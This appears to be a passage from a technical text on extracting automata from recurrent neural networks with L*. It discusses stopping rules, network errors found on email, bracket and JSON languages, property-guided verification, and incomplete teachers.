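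A limit on the number of states, as in Bounded-L*, does not depend on the computer's speed and keeps the automaton small enough to read. But the right number is hard to choose. Ye and colleagues chose a limit of 250 rounds because in trial runs the distance from the clean automaton had roughly stopped changing by then, but a user with a trained network has no clean automaton to measure against. The limit is also imprecise with L*, since a single counterexample can add hundreds of states before the next hypothesis.

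Limiting the length of words makes sense if the network will never read longer ones. The teacher can do this by rejecting every word above the limit. The language is then finite and therefore regular, so L* is sure to terminate if the oracle is perfect. However, the automaton now has to count symbols. With a limit of 40, the automaton for `(10)*` grows from 3 states to 42, exactly as many as aⁿbⁿ needs with the same limit. The number of states therefore no longer distinguishes a simple regular language from one that is not regular. Bounded-L* avoids this problem by stopping when a query would exceed the limit.

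The remaining option is to stop when agreement is high enough. Unlike the usual PAC test, this rule tolerates a few disagreements. To estimate agreement to within α, with a probability of error of at most γ, it is enough to draw

ln(2/γ) / (2α²)

random words, a formula that Ye and colleagues use for their distances. For a margin of one percentage point and 95 percent confidence, this comes to about 18,400 words, whatever the size of the automaton or the network. A user who wants the same confidence for ten hypotheses at once needs about 30,000 words for each.

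Stopping at a target agreement is the best of these rules because agreement measures what the user wants to know, which is how closely the automaton matches the network. It does so only for the distribution that supplies the words. The rule still needs a time limit as a backup, because on the LSTMs with 100 hidden values, a target of 90 percent would have kept the learner running past 1,000 seconds. The user can also stop when agreement no longer improves much. On those networks, the last 500 seconds added almost 200 states but only one or two percentage points of agreement.

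The learner can return an earlier automaton instead of the last one. Ye and colleagues saved a copy every ten rounds and returned the smallest one that was very close to the final automaton. When 0.1 percent of verdicts were reversed, this reduced the average size from 67 states to 45 without lowering the gain. The rule works just as well for a trained network because it compares the automata only with each other.

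### What an early automaton is worth

If the learner reaches the limit while processing a counterexample, it returns an automaton that the oracle has already shown to be wrong on at least one word, whereas an automaton the oracle accepted might be exactly right.

If L* is stopped early, the size of its last hypothesis is still a lower bound, so if that hypothesis has 800 states, any DFA for the network's language needs at least 800. However long the hypotheses have been growing, their growth does not prove that the language is not regular, since the next hypothesis could be the final one.

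Only a separate test can establish how well the automaton describes the network, because neither its size nor the running time shows this. On the badly trained networks, automata with more than 700 states agreed with the network on 82 to 90 percent of the training words. On the email network, which had classified all its training and test words correctly, the automaton with 134 states did little better than chance on the training words. About a dozen states would have been enough for the intended language. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for a small DFA to represent.

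## Errors found in networks that had passed their tests

For the email network of Weiss and colleagues, L* proposed a hypothesis with 134 states and then ran out of time without finding an automaton that described the network well. The intended language needs only about a dozen states and none of the 134 is spurious, so the network must deviate from that language somewhere. Counterexamples can show where, but the network classifies many of them correctly.

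### Counterexamples and errors

An error is a word that the network classifies differently from the intended language, while a counterexample is a word that the network and the hypothesis classify differently. Because every word is either accepted or rejected, exactly one of the two classifies a counterexample correctly. If the hypothesis is correct, the counterexample is an error of the network; otherwise, it is a mistake in the hypothesis for the learner to correct.

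Suppose a network trained on `(10)*` also accepts 0110. The first hypothesis accepts only the empty word, so 10 is a counterexample but not an error, since the network correctly accepts it. When L* proposes the correct three-state automaton for `(10)*`, 0110 is both a counterexample and an error. Once L* has added the states needed to accept 0110, the hypothesis agrees with the network on that word, so further equivalence queries will not return it even though it is still an error.

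Telling errors from other counterexamples requires a specification, a source of correct verdicts that does not depend on the network. In *Beyond Pass/Fail*, Rahman and Eisty (2025) review learning-based testing, in which testers learn a model of a program and use it to choose new test inputs. In the general procedure they describe, a specification gives the expected output for each input. Weiss and colleagues had a specification for each of their networks because they chose the language themselves. A user who has only a set of labelled examples must judge each new word by hand.

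### Email addresses without an @

The email network was an LSTM that read words over 38 symbols: the letters, the digits, the full stop and @. Weiss and colleagues trained it on 40,000 words and tested it on 2,000, and it classified all of them correctly. They gave the oracle one valid address, `0@m.com`, as a starting point. The oracle then found seven counterexamples in a total of 26 seconds of searching:

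| Counterexample | Network | Intended language | Which was wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `@@y.net` | reject | reject | hypothesis |
| `25.net` | accept | reject | network |
| `5x.nem` | accept | reject | network |
| `0ch.nom` | reject | reject | hypothesis |
| `9s.not` | reject | reject | hypothesis |
| `2hs.net` | accept | reject | network |
| `@cp.net` | reject | reject | hypothesis |

None of the three errors contains an @, and `5x.nem` also has an invalid ending. The other four counterexamples only corrected L*. Two of them, `0ch.nom` and `9s.not`, closely resemble `5x.nem`, so L* had probably generalized too far from that error.

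The regular expression that Weiss and colleagues print as the specification has a small flaw. It requires an address to begin with a letter, but they count `0@m.com` as valid. Under the printed expression, this word would be a fourth error, since the network accepts it. The three errors in the table are errors in either case, because every valid address needs an @.

### An unbalanced word deep in the nesting

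The GRU for balanced parentheses was trained on about 44,600 words, with parentheses nested up to 11 deep. It classified all of these words correctly and scored at least 99.9 percent on a separate test. It also classified the first eight counterexamples correctly.

The ninth of the ten counterexamples revealed an error in the network. It has the letter v inside eight opening parentheses, and its parentheses do not balance. The hypothesis correctly rejected it, but the network accepted it. The next automaton no longer described balanced parentheses up to any nesting depth. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to random peculiarities of its training data.

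None of the counterexamples for the LSTM trained on the same language was an error, but L* ran out of time while processing the last one, so the lack of errors does not show that the LSTM had learned the language any better.

### Why the tests missed these words

The 2,000 test words for the email network came from the same source as its training words. Weiss and colleagues wrote a program that built valid addresses by joining two random strings with an @ and adding an ending such as `.com`. The invalid words were partly random words and partly valid addresses in which the program had added, removed, changed or moved up to nine symbols. It could produce `25.net` by removing the first three symbols of `ab@25.net`, but this is one of a great many possible changes. A random word is even less likely to look like `25.net`, since only about one in 2.3 million random words of six symbols consists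 of two letters or digits followed by `.net`.

The separate test for the parentheses network used up to 1,000 uniformly random words at each of the lengths 1, 4, 7, ..., 28. Uniform sampling hardly ever produces deep nesting, so fewer than three in ten such test sets would contain even one balanced word nested three or more levels deep. A classifier that handled two levels correctly and rejected everything deeper would therefore usually score 100 percent. The test could reveal little about a mistake that appears only at about nine levels.

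The email network also had to pass a uniform test of this kind. The test was even less demanding for this network, because the sample almost certainly contained no valid addresses, so a network that rejected every word would have passed.

The training data for the parentheses network included deeply nested words, some of them unbalanced words made by altering balanced ones. The network classified all of these correctly but still accepted a new unbalanced word.

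### An error found after the correct automaton

Weiss and colleagues describe two more networks with perfect scores on 20,000 training words and 2,000 test words. One was an LSTM for a counting language over the letters a to z and the digits 1 to 5. Letters can appear anywhere in a word, but its digits must be one or more 1s, then one or more 2s, and so on up to 5.

L* proposed the correct automaton for this language after two counterexamples and 9.5 seconds. Extraction would have ended there if the network had learned the language as well as its test scores suggested, but the oracle searched for another 85 seconds and found `aca11`, which the network accepts although it contains no digit above 1. Because the proposed automaton was already correct, any string on which the network disagreed with it had to be a network error.

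The oracle found the remaining counterexamples much faster, in under six seconds each. Four of them were also errors, each made up of a few letters followed by 11, such as `blw11` and `drxr11`. When time ran out, the automaton L* had built had 118 states, while the intended language needs only seven.

The 118-state automaton agreed with the network on every training word. So did the seven-state automaton for the intended language, because the network had classified all those words correctly. The training words therefore gave no evidence about which automaton described the network better. Rahman and Eisty credit a 1982 paper by Budd and Angluin with the related idea that a set of tests is adequate if the model inferred from it is equivalent to the program. By that standard, a set of words that fits both automata is not adequate.

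The other network was a GRU trained on simple lists in the JSON data format, with square brackets around items separated by commas. The network was wrong on eight of the 13 counterexamples the oracle found. It accepted `[0,F`, a two-item list without its closing bracket, and `[S,,`, which also has an extra comma. After 400 seconds, the automaton had 441 states, although six are enough for the intended language.

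### A misplaced bracket in Dyck-3

The GRU that Weiss and colleagues trained on Dyck-3 was a language model, so it had no classification score. Its cross-entropy loss, which measures how well it predicted the next symbol, was about 1.7 on the training, validation and test words alike.

When the counterexample `[([])]` made the hypothesis grow from 26 to 47 states, Weiss and colleagues looked for short words that led to one of the new accepting states. They found `[([a]])`, which the network accepts even though its last two brackets are in the wrong order. The error starts at the letter a, which should have no effect. They found this error by reading the automaton, and the oracle later returned another incorrectly nested word that the network accepts.

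The similar losses did not rule out errors like these. A model that gives a wrong bracket a probability of 0.01 adds only about 0.01 to the average loss at that position, because it takes that probability away from other symbols. But an acceptor with a threshold of 0.01 then accepts the wrong bracket.

The network also rejects the empty word, which belongs to Dyck-3. The training words had between 1 and 100 symbols, so they did not include the empty word. Both kinds of error depend on the threshold. A higher threshold might exclude the misplaced bracket, but it could also exclude correct words.

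### What other oracles found

Random sampling found none of the errors in the email and parentheses networks. Its two counterexamples for the parentheses GRU were `))` and `(()i)ma`, both of which the network classified correctly.

The network was also right about all 23 counterexamples that Weiss and colleagues found by sampling short words from the Dyck-3 model itself. Sampling from a model mostly produces words to which it gives a high probability, but the misplaced bracket may have had a probability barely above the threshold.

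Later work with conformance testing also found errors. Muškardin and colleagues recommend tests guided by the learned automaton to find inputs that a network misclassifies because it has generalized badly. The clearest case is the network they tested on the third Tomita language. As with the counting language, L* had already reached the intended automaton, so the next counterexample that random-W found had to be a string that the network misclassified.

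### Letting a property guide the search

The specification can also help choose which words to try. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues write the specification as a DFA that accepts every word the network is allowed to accept. This DFA need not describe the intended language completely. For example, valid XML documents do not form a regular language, but a DFA can check that every opening tag is later followed by a matching closing tag.

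The procedure combines L* with an exact comparison of automata:

1. L* builds a hypothesis from the network's answers to membership queries.
2. A standard algorithm looks for a word that the hypothesis accepts and the specification forbids.
3. If it finds one, the network classifies the word. If the network accepts it, the word is an error and the search ends. If the network rejects it, the word is a counterexample, and L* uses it to build a better hypothesis.
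4. If there is no such word, the procedure draws random words and looks for one that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. L* learns from any such word. If none turns up, the procedure reports that the network satisfies the specification, with a statistical guarantee of the PAC kind.

Every word from step 2 either proves an error or corrects the hypothesis. The search also concentrates on forbidden words, while an ordinary equivalence oracle may spend most of its time on harmless differences. The method by Mayr, Visca and Yovine is similar, but uses L* to learn only the set of forbidden words that the network accepts.

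As described, the procedure finds only words the network wrongly accepts. To find words the network wrongly rejects, the user supplies a DFA for the words it must accept, then swaps accept and reject in both the DFA and the network's output.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested the procedure on 30 LSTMs trained on random DFAs with up to 30 states and five letters. They made 138 specifications by turning some rejecting states of these DFAs into accepting ones, so each specification allowed more words than the intended language. They compared the procedure with plain random sampling and with learning a complete automaton before checking it. Each run was limited to ten minutes.

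| Method | Cases with an error found | Average length of the error | Average time | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 122 | 111 | 92 s | 286,063 |
| Learn first, check afterwards | 30 | 7 | 444 s | 3,701,916 |
| Guided by the property | 109 | 11 | 21 s | 28,318 |

The guided search was much faster than learning a complete automaton, and its final automata averaged 26 states instead of 319. Random sampling was slower but found errors in 13 more cases. This is consistent with its failure on the email network, because Khmelnitsky and colleagues kept any network with a training accuracy above 95 percent, and some of these may have made mistakes often enough for random words to reveal them. The clearer advantage of the guided search is that the errors it found were about a tenth as long, which makes them easier to understand.

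A second experiment used seven networks trained to recognise contact sequences, with an average test accuracy of 99 percent. A contact sequence is a list of people along which an infection could have spread, because each person met the next after meeting the previous one. The data came from recorded contacts in places such as a hospital and a school. The specification required only that adjacent people in the list had met, at any time.

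The guided search found an error in all seven networks, taking about 0.4 seconds on average. Each error was a list of two people who had never met. The search's hypotheses had only two states, so the specification probably contributed more than the learning did. Random sampling also found an error in every network and was almost as fast. Its lists averaged about 13 people, mostly because one had 71, while the others had two to seven. The training sequences had 5 to 15 people, so a list of two is an unusual input for these networks.

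### From one error to a family of errors

The learned automaton can also show whether an error is part of a pattern. The guided search found that a network accepted the forbidden word abcee. In the hypothesis, the letters abce form a loop from one state back to itself. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated this loop up to 100 times before the final e, and the network accepted all 100 of the resulting words, which the specification forbade.

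They automated this by running the hypothesis and the specification side by side. For each prefix of an error, they looked for loops that return both automata to their states after that prefix. Such a loop can be repeated any number of times without changing whether either automaton accepts the word. The specification therefore forbids the longer words, and the hypothesis predicts that the network will accept them. This prediction can be wrong, so the procedure runs the network on the words with 1 to 100 repetitions of the loop.

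Khmelnitsky and colleagues call the pattern a "faulty flow" if more than 20 of these 100 words are errors. They found one for 81 of the 109 errors. The rule is lenient, since up to 79 of the words may be classified correctly, and it doesn't establish what happens beyond 100 repetitions. But unlike a single long random word, it can show that an error comes from something the network does repeatedly.

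### How often such errors occur

Each of these errors is certain because the network's classification of the word contradicts the specification. The email network misclassified three of its seven counterexamples, and the JSON network misclassified eight of its 13. These shares are not error rates, because the oracle looks for words on which the hypothesis and the network disagree, and so selects unusual words.

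The test scores are also compatible with the errors. Half of the 2,000 test words for the email network were invalid addresses, and the network rejected all 1,000 of them. With 95 percent confidence, it therefore accepts at most about 0.3 percent of the invalid words that the test program produces. The three errors do not change that estimate, because they are not a random sample of the program's output.

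The number of words sampled from a fixed distribution before an error appears gives some information about how frequent errors are. On the third Tomita language, uniform sampling needed 33,929 words to find the network's first error, which suggests a rate of roughly one in 34,000 uniform words, although an estimate from a single run is very rough. The 1,428 words that random-W needed cannot be used to estimate this rate, because its choice of words depended on the hypothesis.

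A large family of errors can also be rare. The pattern from abcee contains one word each of length five, nine, thirteen and so on. With an alphabet of five letters, a uniformly random five-letter word has a 1 in 3,125 chance of being abcee, and a random nine-letter word has about a 1 in 2 million chance of belonging to the family.

These figures don't measure how often the networks err on natural inputs, such as the email addresses that people type into a form. Estimating that rate would require a random sample of those inputs and the correct label for each. Weiss and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Gorman and Sproat that did something similar with an LSTM for converting written numbers into words. The network made no errors on a development set of 2.2 million examples but made a few on a separate set of 240,000, fewer than one per 10,000.

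## What the network's answer means on inputs unlike its training data

Few of the words in L*'s membership queries resemble natural inputs. The learner fills a cell in its table by joining a prefix, a symbol and a suffix, and the result may be a word that nobody would write. The network still accepts or rejects it, and L* treats that answer like any other.

### Where the unusual words come from

For example, with the email network of Weiss and colleagues, L* queries only the empty word and the 38 single symbols before its first equivalence query. If the network rejects them all, the first hypothesis rejects every word, and the valid address `0@m.com` is a counterexample. Suppose the learner adds all prefixes of this address to S, and E contains the empty suffix, `m`, `om`, `com`, `.com`, `m.com` and `@m.com`. If the network has learned the intended language, this table is closed and consistent.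 It has 305 rows and 2,135 cells, but only 222 of the cells, about one in ten, correspond to valid addresses.

| Prefix in S | Symbol | Suffix | Word | Valid address? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `0@` | `a` | `.com` | `0@a.com` | yes |
| `0@m.co` | `.` | `om` | `0@m.co.om` | yes |
| empty word | `@` | `@m.com` | `@@m.com` | no |
| `0@m.com` | `@` | `m.com` | `0@m.com@m.com` | no |

The equivalence oracle also produces unusual words. Its first counterexample after `0@m.com` was `@@y.net`, which the network correctly rejected. A learner that adds all prefixes of a counterexample then extends this word too, and may query the network on `@@y.net@m.com`.

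Some of these words are closer to the training data than they look. The invalid training words included valid addresses with up to nine changes, and a few changes are enough to produce `@@y.net`. The program that made these changes would almost never produce `0@m.com@m.com`, because it would have to insert six particular symbols in the right places.

### Two readings of the same answer

On one reading, L* studies the network for its own sake:

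1. The trained network computes a function that gives a verdict on every word over the alphabet, and this function is what the user wants to describe.
2. Running the network on a word gives the value of the function.
3. L* keeps two states apart only if the network's verdicts separate them.

No answer can then be wrong, and an automaton with 800 states is a true finding about a complicated network.

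On the other reading, the network is evidence about the language it was trained on:

1. The user wants to know the intended language, or the rule that the network took from its training data.
2. Training ties the network's verdicts to that language only on words similar to the training words.
3. On all other words the verdict is a side effect of weights that training adjusted for different words, so it is arbitrary.
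4. L* gives every verdict the same weight.

Part of a large automaton then describes noise.

Weiss and colleagues come close to holding both views. They write that a complicated automaton is "not necessarily incorrect", because its complexity comes from the network's own behaviour, but they also call for a way to recognise and overcome "noise" in that behaviour. The two views are compatible because they concern different questions about the same table. The premises of the first reading hold for any deterministic acceptor. The third premise of the second reading is an empirical claim, and how well it holds depends on the kind of unfamiliar word.

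### Words longer than any in training

The program that generated the email training data joined two strings of two to eight symbols each. An address with a twenty-letter name belongs to the intended language, which sets no limit on length, but the program would rarely have generated one. If the network rejects such addresses, then on the first reading this is a fact about the network, and any DFA for its language needs states to track the length.

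A network's answers on words of unfamiliar length are not always arbitrary, so length alone does not justify dismissing the rejection, as the second reading would. The recurrent network of van Rossem and Saxe stayed correct far beyond its training lengths, while the Parity transformers of Adriaensen and Maene were no more accurate than chance near the end of long words. A user therefore has to test the network on long words with known labels before deciding whether its answers on such words carry any information about the intended language.

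L* often queries only words within the training lengths. For the random languages with five or ten states, no counterexample was longer than 20 symbols. Joining a prefix and a suffix of that length gives a word of about 40 symbols, well below the 100 symbols of the longest training words. L* can more easily exceed the nesting depth of the training data. The training words for balanced parentheses had a depth of at most 11, but a prefix of nine opening parentheses, followed by a suffix that starts with three more, reaches a depth of 12 after twelve symbols.

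### Words with an impossible order of symbols

No valid address begins with two @ symbols, so `@@y.net` is outside the intended language. The training data included invalid words, so the network had been trained to reject words like this one.

The network was wrong about other invalid words, such as `25.net`. On the second reading this is one more arbitrary answer, but answers that training did not determine can still follow a pattern. All five misclassified words found for the LSTM for the counting language were a few letters followed by 11, such as `aca11`. Dismissing these answers as noise would have meant missing a systematic error. The pattern also matters in practice if strangers can send words to the network, because they can choose ones it gets wrong.

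A language model trains only on correct words, but this still gives it a basis for judging incorrect ones. The probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1, so training that raises the probability of the correct continuations lowers that of all the others. The Dyck-3 model of Weiss and colleagues rejected `[}`, the third counterexample in its extraction, although it had never trained on a mismatched pair. The acceptor also enters an artificial dead state after a symbol below the threshold, so the hidden states that the model would compute after that symbol don't affect the verdict.

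### Prefixes of valid words

L* constantly queries prefixes, because S contains every prefix of its members, but the network may not have been trained to classify them. Weiss and colleagues trained the networks for the Tomita languages and the random automata to classify every prefix of each training word, but trained those for balanced parentheses and email addresses only on complete words. Labeling every prefix of 5,000 words that average about 50 symbols gives about 250,000 labels, while the email network's 40,000 training words gave one label each.

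When a network trains on the whole word `0@m.com`, the training error depends only on how it classifies the full word. Training therefore adjusts the hidden state after `0@m.co` only to get that final classification right, regardless of what the classifier would output at that point. The training data did include some truncated addresses as invalid words, but far fewer than one for every prefix. The second reading is most plausible here, because the network's classification partway through a word may be only a by-product of learning to classify whole words.

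The first reading still applies, because `0@m.co` is a word and the network either accepts or rejects it. How much the network's unexpected answers complicate the automaton depends on how regular they are. If the network wrongly accepted every address cut off after `.co`, the automaton would only need a different label on an existing state. If it accepted `0@m.co` and rejected `0@k.co`, L* would have to add states to record which domain name came before `.co`.

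Shortening a counterexample to the first prefix on which the network and the hypothesis automaton disagree is also risky when the network was trained on whole words, because this is likely to select one of these by-products.

The published results do not show how much the training method matters. The networks trained on every prefix mostly gave small, accurate automata, while L* ran out of time on the email network and on both networks for balanced parentheses. But those three networks also had much larger alphabets, and balanced parentheses is not a regular language. Training on every prefix does not guarantee a small automaton. Weiss and colleagues used it for the networks with ten-letter alphabets, whose automata grew to about 800 states.

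### People as teachers

The problem predates the use of networks as teachers. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes an attempt by Kevin Lang and Eric Baum to recognise handwritten digits with a query-learning algorithm, which generated images for people to label. A typical image was a random-looking blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people labelled such images so inconsistently that the attempt failed. Lang and Baum published the result in 1992 as "Query learning can work poorly when a human oracle is used".

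The queries had caused no such trouble when a network answered them. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang had earlier used queries to learn random target networks with 200 hidden units. The target network defined the right answer for every input, as the first reading assumes, including points halfway between two classes. Ordinary training without queries had struggled on smaller targets. With 100 inputs and 50 hidden units, Baum and Lang trained for 150 hours of computing time and fitted only 90 percent of the training data.

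A recurrent acceptor answers every query, and repeating a query always produces the same answer. Angluin and colleagues call such answers persistent, and they note that persistent errors are generally harder to deal with because asking again reveals nothing. A person shown a blurred image can decline to answer or give a different answer the next time, and Lang and Baum could tell from the labels that something was wrong. With a network, the only warning is an automaton that keeps growing, which could equally mean that the network has learned a complicated language.

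The comparison with blurs is imperfect because a blur may have no correct label, whereas a formal language classifies every word, so a person who knows the rule can quickly check `@@y.net`. A closer parallel would be giving a random list of words to a network that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

### Letting the teacher say "don't know"

One remedy is the limited membership query defined by Angluin and colleagues, which the teacher answers either correctly or with "I don't know". In one version of their model, the final hypothesis may classify the words that got "I don't know" in any way. They measure the missing information by L, the number of these words plus the sum of their lengths.

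For DFAs, they prove a stronger result: if equivalence queries are answered correctly, an algorithm can learn the exact language in time polynomial in L and the usual parameters, even when the teacher gives wrong answers on those words instead of declining. This works because a finite list of exceptions adds only a limited number of states to a DFA. They also show that any class of languages that can be learned from such wrong answers can be learned from "I don't know" answers.

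For networks, the problem is that L can be very large. Suppose the teacher declines to answer about any word that begins with two @ symbols. There are 38⁵, or about 79 million, such words of length seven, and these alone push L above 600 million. Without a limit on length, L is infinite, yet a DFA with four states can recognise the whole set. Angluin and colleagues mention a model by Frazier and others that suits such cases better because it allows sets of "don't know" answers that are large but simple to describe. In that model, the learner has to learn which words the teacher declines to classify as well as which ones it accepts.

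Grinchtein and Leucker (2006), in *Learning Finite-State Machines from Inexperienced Teachers*, keep the table of L* but leave a cell blank when the teacher doesn't know the answer. With blanks, the table may no longer determine which prefixes lead to the same state. Suppose it has one column, where three prefixes have the entries accept, blank and reject. The second prefix could share a state with either of the others, but not with both. Finding the smallest automaton that fits the definite answers requires making many such choices together, and is NP-hard in general. Grinchtein and Leucker translate the problem into a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values of the variables that make the formula true.

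Their method is as efficient as Angluin's if the teacher answers every query, but the running time is hard to predict when some queries go unanswered. They compared three versions of their program with an older one on ten incompletely specified machines, none of which was a neural network. Their first version was about 420 times as fast as the older program on one machine, but took 27 times as long on another. Their best version took about one and a half times as long as the older program on that second machine.

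*Automata Learning with an Incomplete Teacher* (Laumen, 2025) presents two later algorithms that follow the same approach, one by Leucker and Neider (2012) and one by Moeller and colleagues (2023). The 2023 algorithm also uses a SAT solver to fill in the missing answers.

Blanks also change what the automaton means. The smallest automaton that fits the definite answers is still no larger than the minimal DFA for the network's language, because that DFA fits them too. But several automata of that size may fit, and they may classify the blank words differently. The classification of `0@m.com@m.com` would then depend on which one the SAT solver found. It would be as arbitrary as before and would no longer describe the network.

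### Restricting queries to valid inputs

A network gives an answer for every input, so someone has to decide which answers to discard. If a DFA describes the inputs the network will receive in use, the teacher can run the network only on those and reject everything else. L* then learns the words that are both valid inputs and accepted by the network.

If the teacher rejects words unlike the training data, the automaton also has to distinguish those words from the rest, which can take more states. For a network that accepts every word, the automaton needs only one state. If the teacher rejects all words that do not contain exactly one @, it needs three, for no @ so far, one, and more than one. The number of states can grow to the product of the sizes of the network's automaton and the automaton that recognizes the allowed words. Leaving the table cells for the other words blank avoids these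 extra states, but then the learner needs a SAT solver.

More seriously, the restriction hides errors. Even the seemingly harmless requirement that an email address contain exactly one @ would exclude six of the seven counterexamples to the hypotheses about the email network, including all three of the network's errors. The restriction is safe only if another program checks every input before it reaches the network.

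Researchers have applied restricted queries to recurrent networks. According to da Silva and Yovine, Barbot and colleagues ran the network only on balanced words when learning grammars for nested languages. Mayr, Visca and Yovine instead restricted the learner to words that a property forbids, because they were looking for violations.

Da Silva and Yovine constructed an artificial target that shows how restricting the learner to valid inputs can hide a simple rule in the target's answers to other inputs. The target accepts every balanced word, with or without one extra closing parenthesis at the front. Under the restriction, the learner obtained a two-state tree automaton and the correct grammar for balanced parentheses. When it could query unbalanced words, it found 1,777 that the target accepted, all with too many closing parentheses.

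Another of their targets accepts every word, yet the learner that could ask about unbalanced words produced a tree automaton with 21 states for it. Several trees can represent the same balanced word, and this learner still rejects all but the standard one without consulting the target. The target treats all words alike, so the extra states must come from that rule. The rule may also account for some of the 53 states learned from the transformer for balanced parentheses, so an automaton's size is evidence about the network only if the network supplied all the answers.

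### Using the classifier's confidence

A classifier usually computes a number and accepts the word if the number is above a cut-off. The teacher could answer "don't know" whenever the number is close to the cut-off, so that the network's own output would determine which answers to discard.

This would work better for the blurs between 5 and 7 than for unfamiliar words. The classifiers of Weiss and colleagues apply a linear function to the hidden state, so its value measures how far that state lies from a flat boundary, not whether any training word led to a similar state. An unfamiliar word like `0@m.com@m.com` may lead to a state far from the boundary, and the network would then appear confident. A familiar word can also lead to a state close to the boundary.

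Measuring how far the network's hidden state on an input is from those reached in training would detect unfamiliar inputs more directly. But this requires the training data, and someone has to choose a distance limit. With either method, the teacher leaves blanks in the table, which causes the problems described above.

### Moving the threshold of a language model

For a language model, the threshold t determines how far L* can go from the training data. Raising t can only remove words from the acceptor's language.

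Take the model of `(10)*` that gives probabilities of 0.55 to the symbol 1, 0.44 to the end symbol and 0.01 to the symbol 0 at the start of a word, and suppose it gives the same probabilities after every 10. After a 1, let it give a 0 nearly all the probability. Three thresholds lead to three different results:

- With t = 0.1, the acceptor's language is `(10)*`.
- With t = 0.5, the end symbol is never probable enough after a complete word, so the acceptor rejects everything.
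- With t = 0.01, a word may begin with 0. No training word does, so every later verdict on such a word depends on hidden states that the model never reached in training.

The model is the same in all three cases. Weiss and colleagues, who used recurrent networks as language models, say this is why extraction from such models requires some tuning.

A threshold can produce the intended language only if it separates correct continuations from incorrect ones. In the example, any threshold above 0.01 and up to 0.44 does this. If a rare but correct symbol has a lower probability than an incorrect symbol elsewhere, no single threshold classifies both correctly. A low threshold then adds incorrect words to the language, and a high one removes correct words.

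A user who is unsure which threshold t to choose can learn an automaton at each of two thresholds. Raising the threshold can only remove words from the language, so if the lower-threshold automaton accepts a word and the higher-threshold one rejects it, the model's verdict on that word may depend on t. A standard algorithm finds the shortest such word. Either automaton may be wrong, so the user can check whether the verdict changes by running the model on that word at both thresholds.
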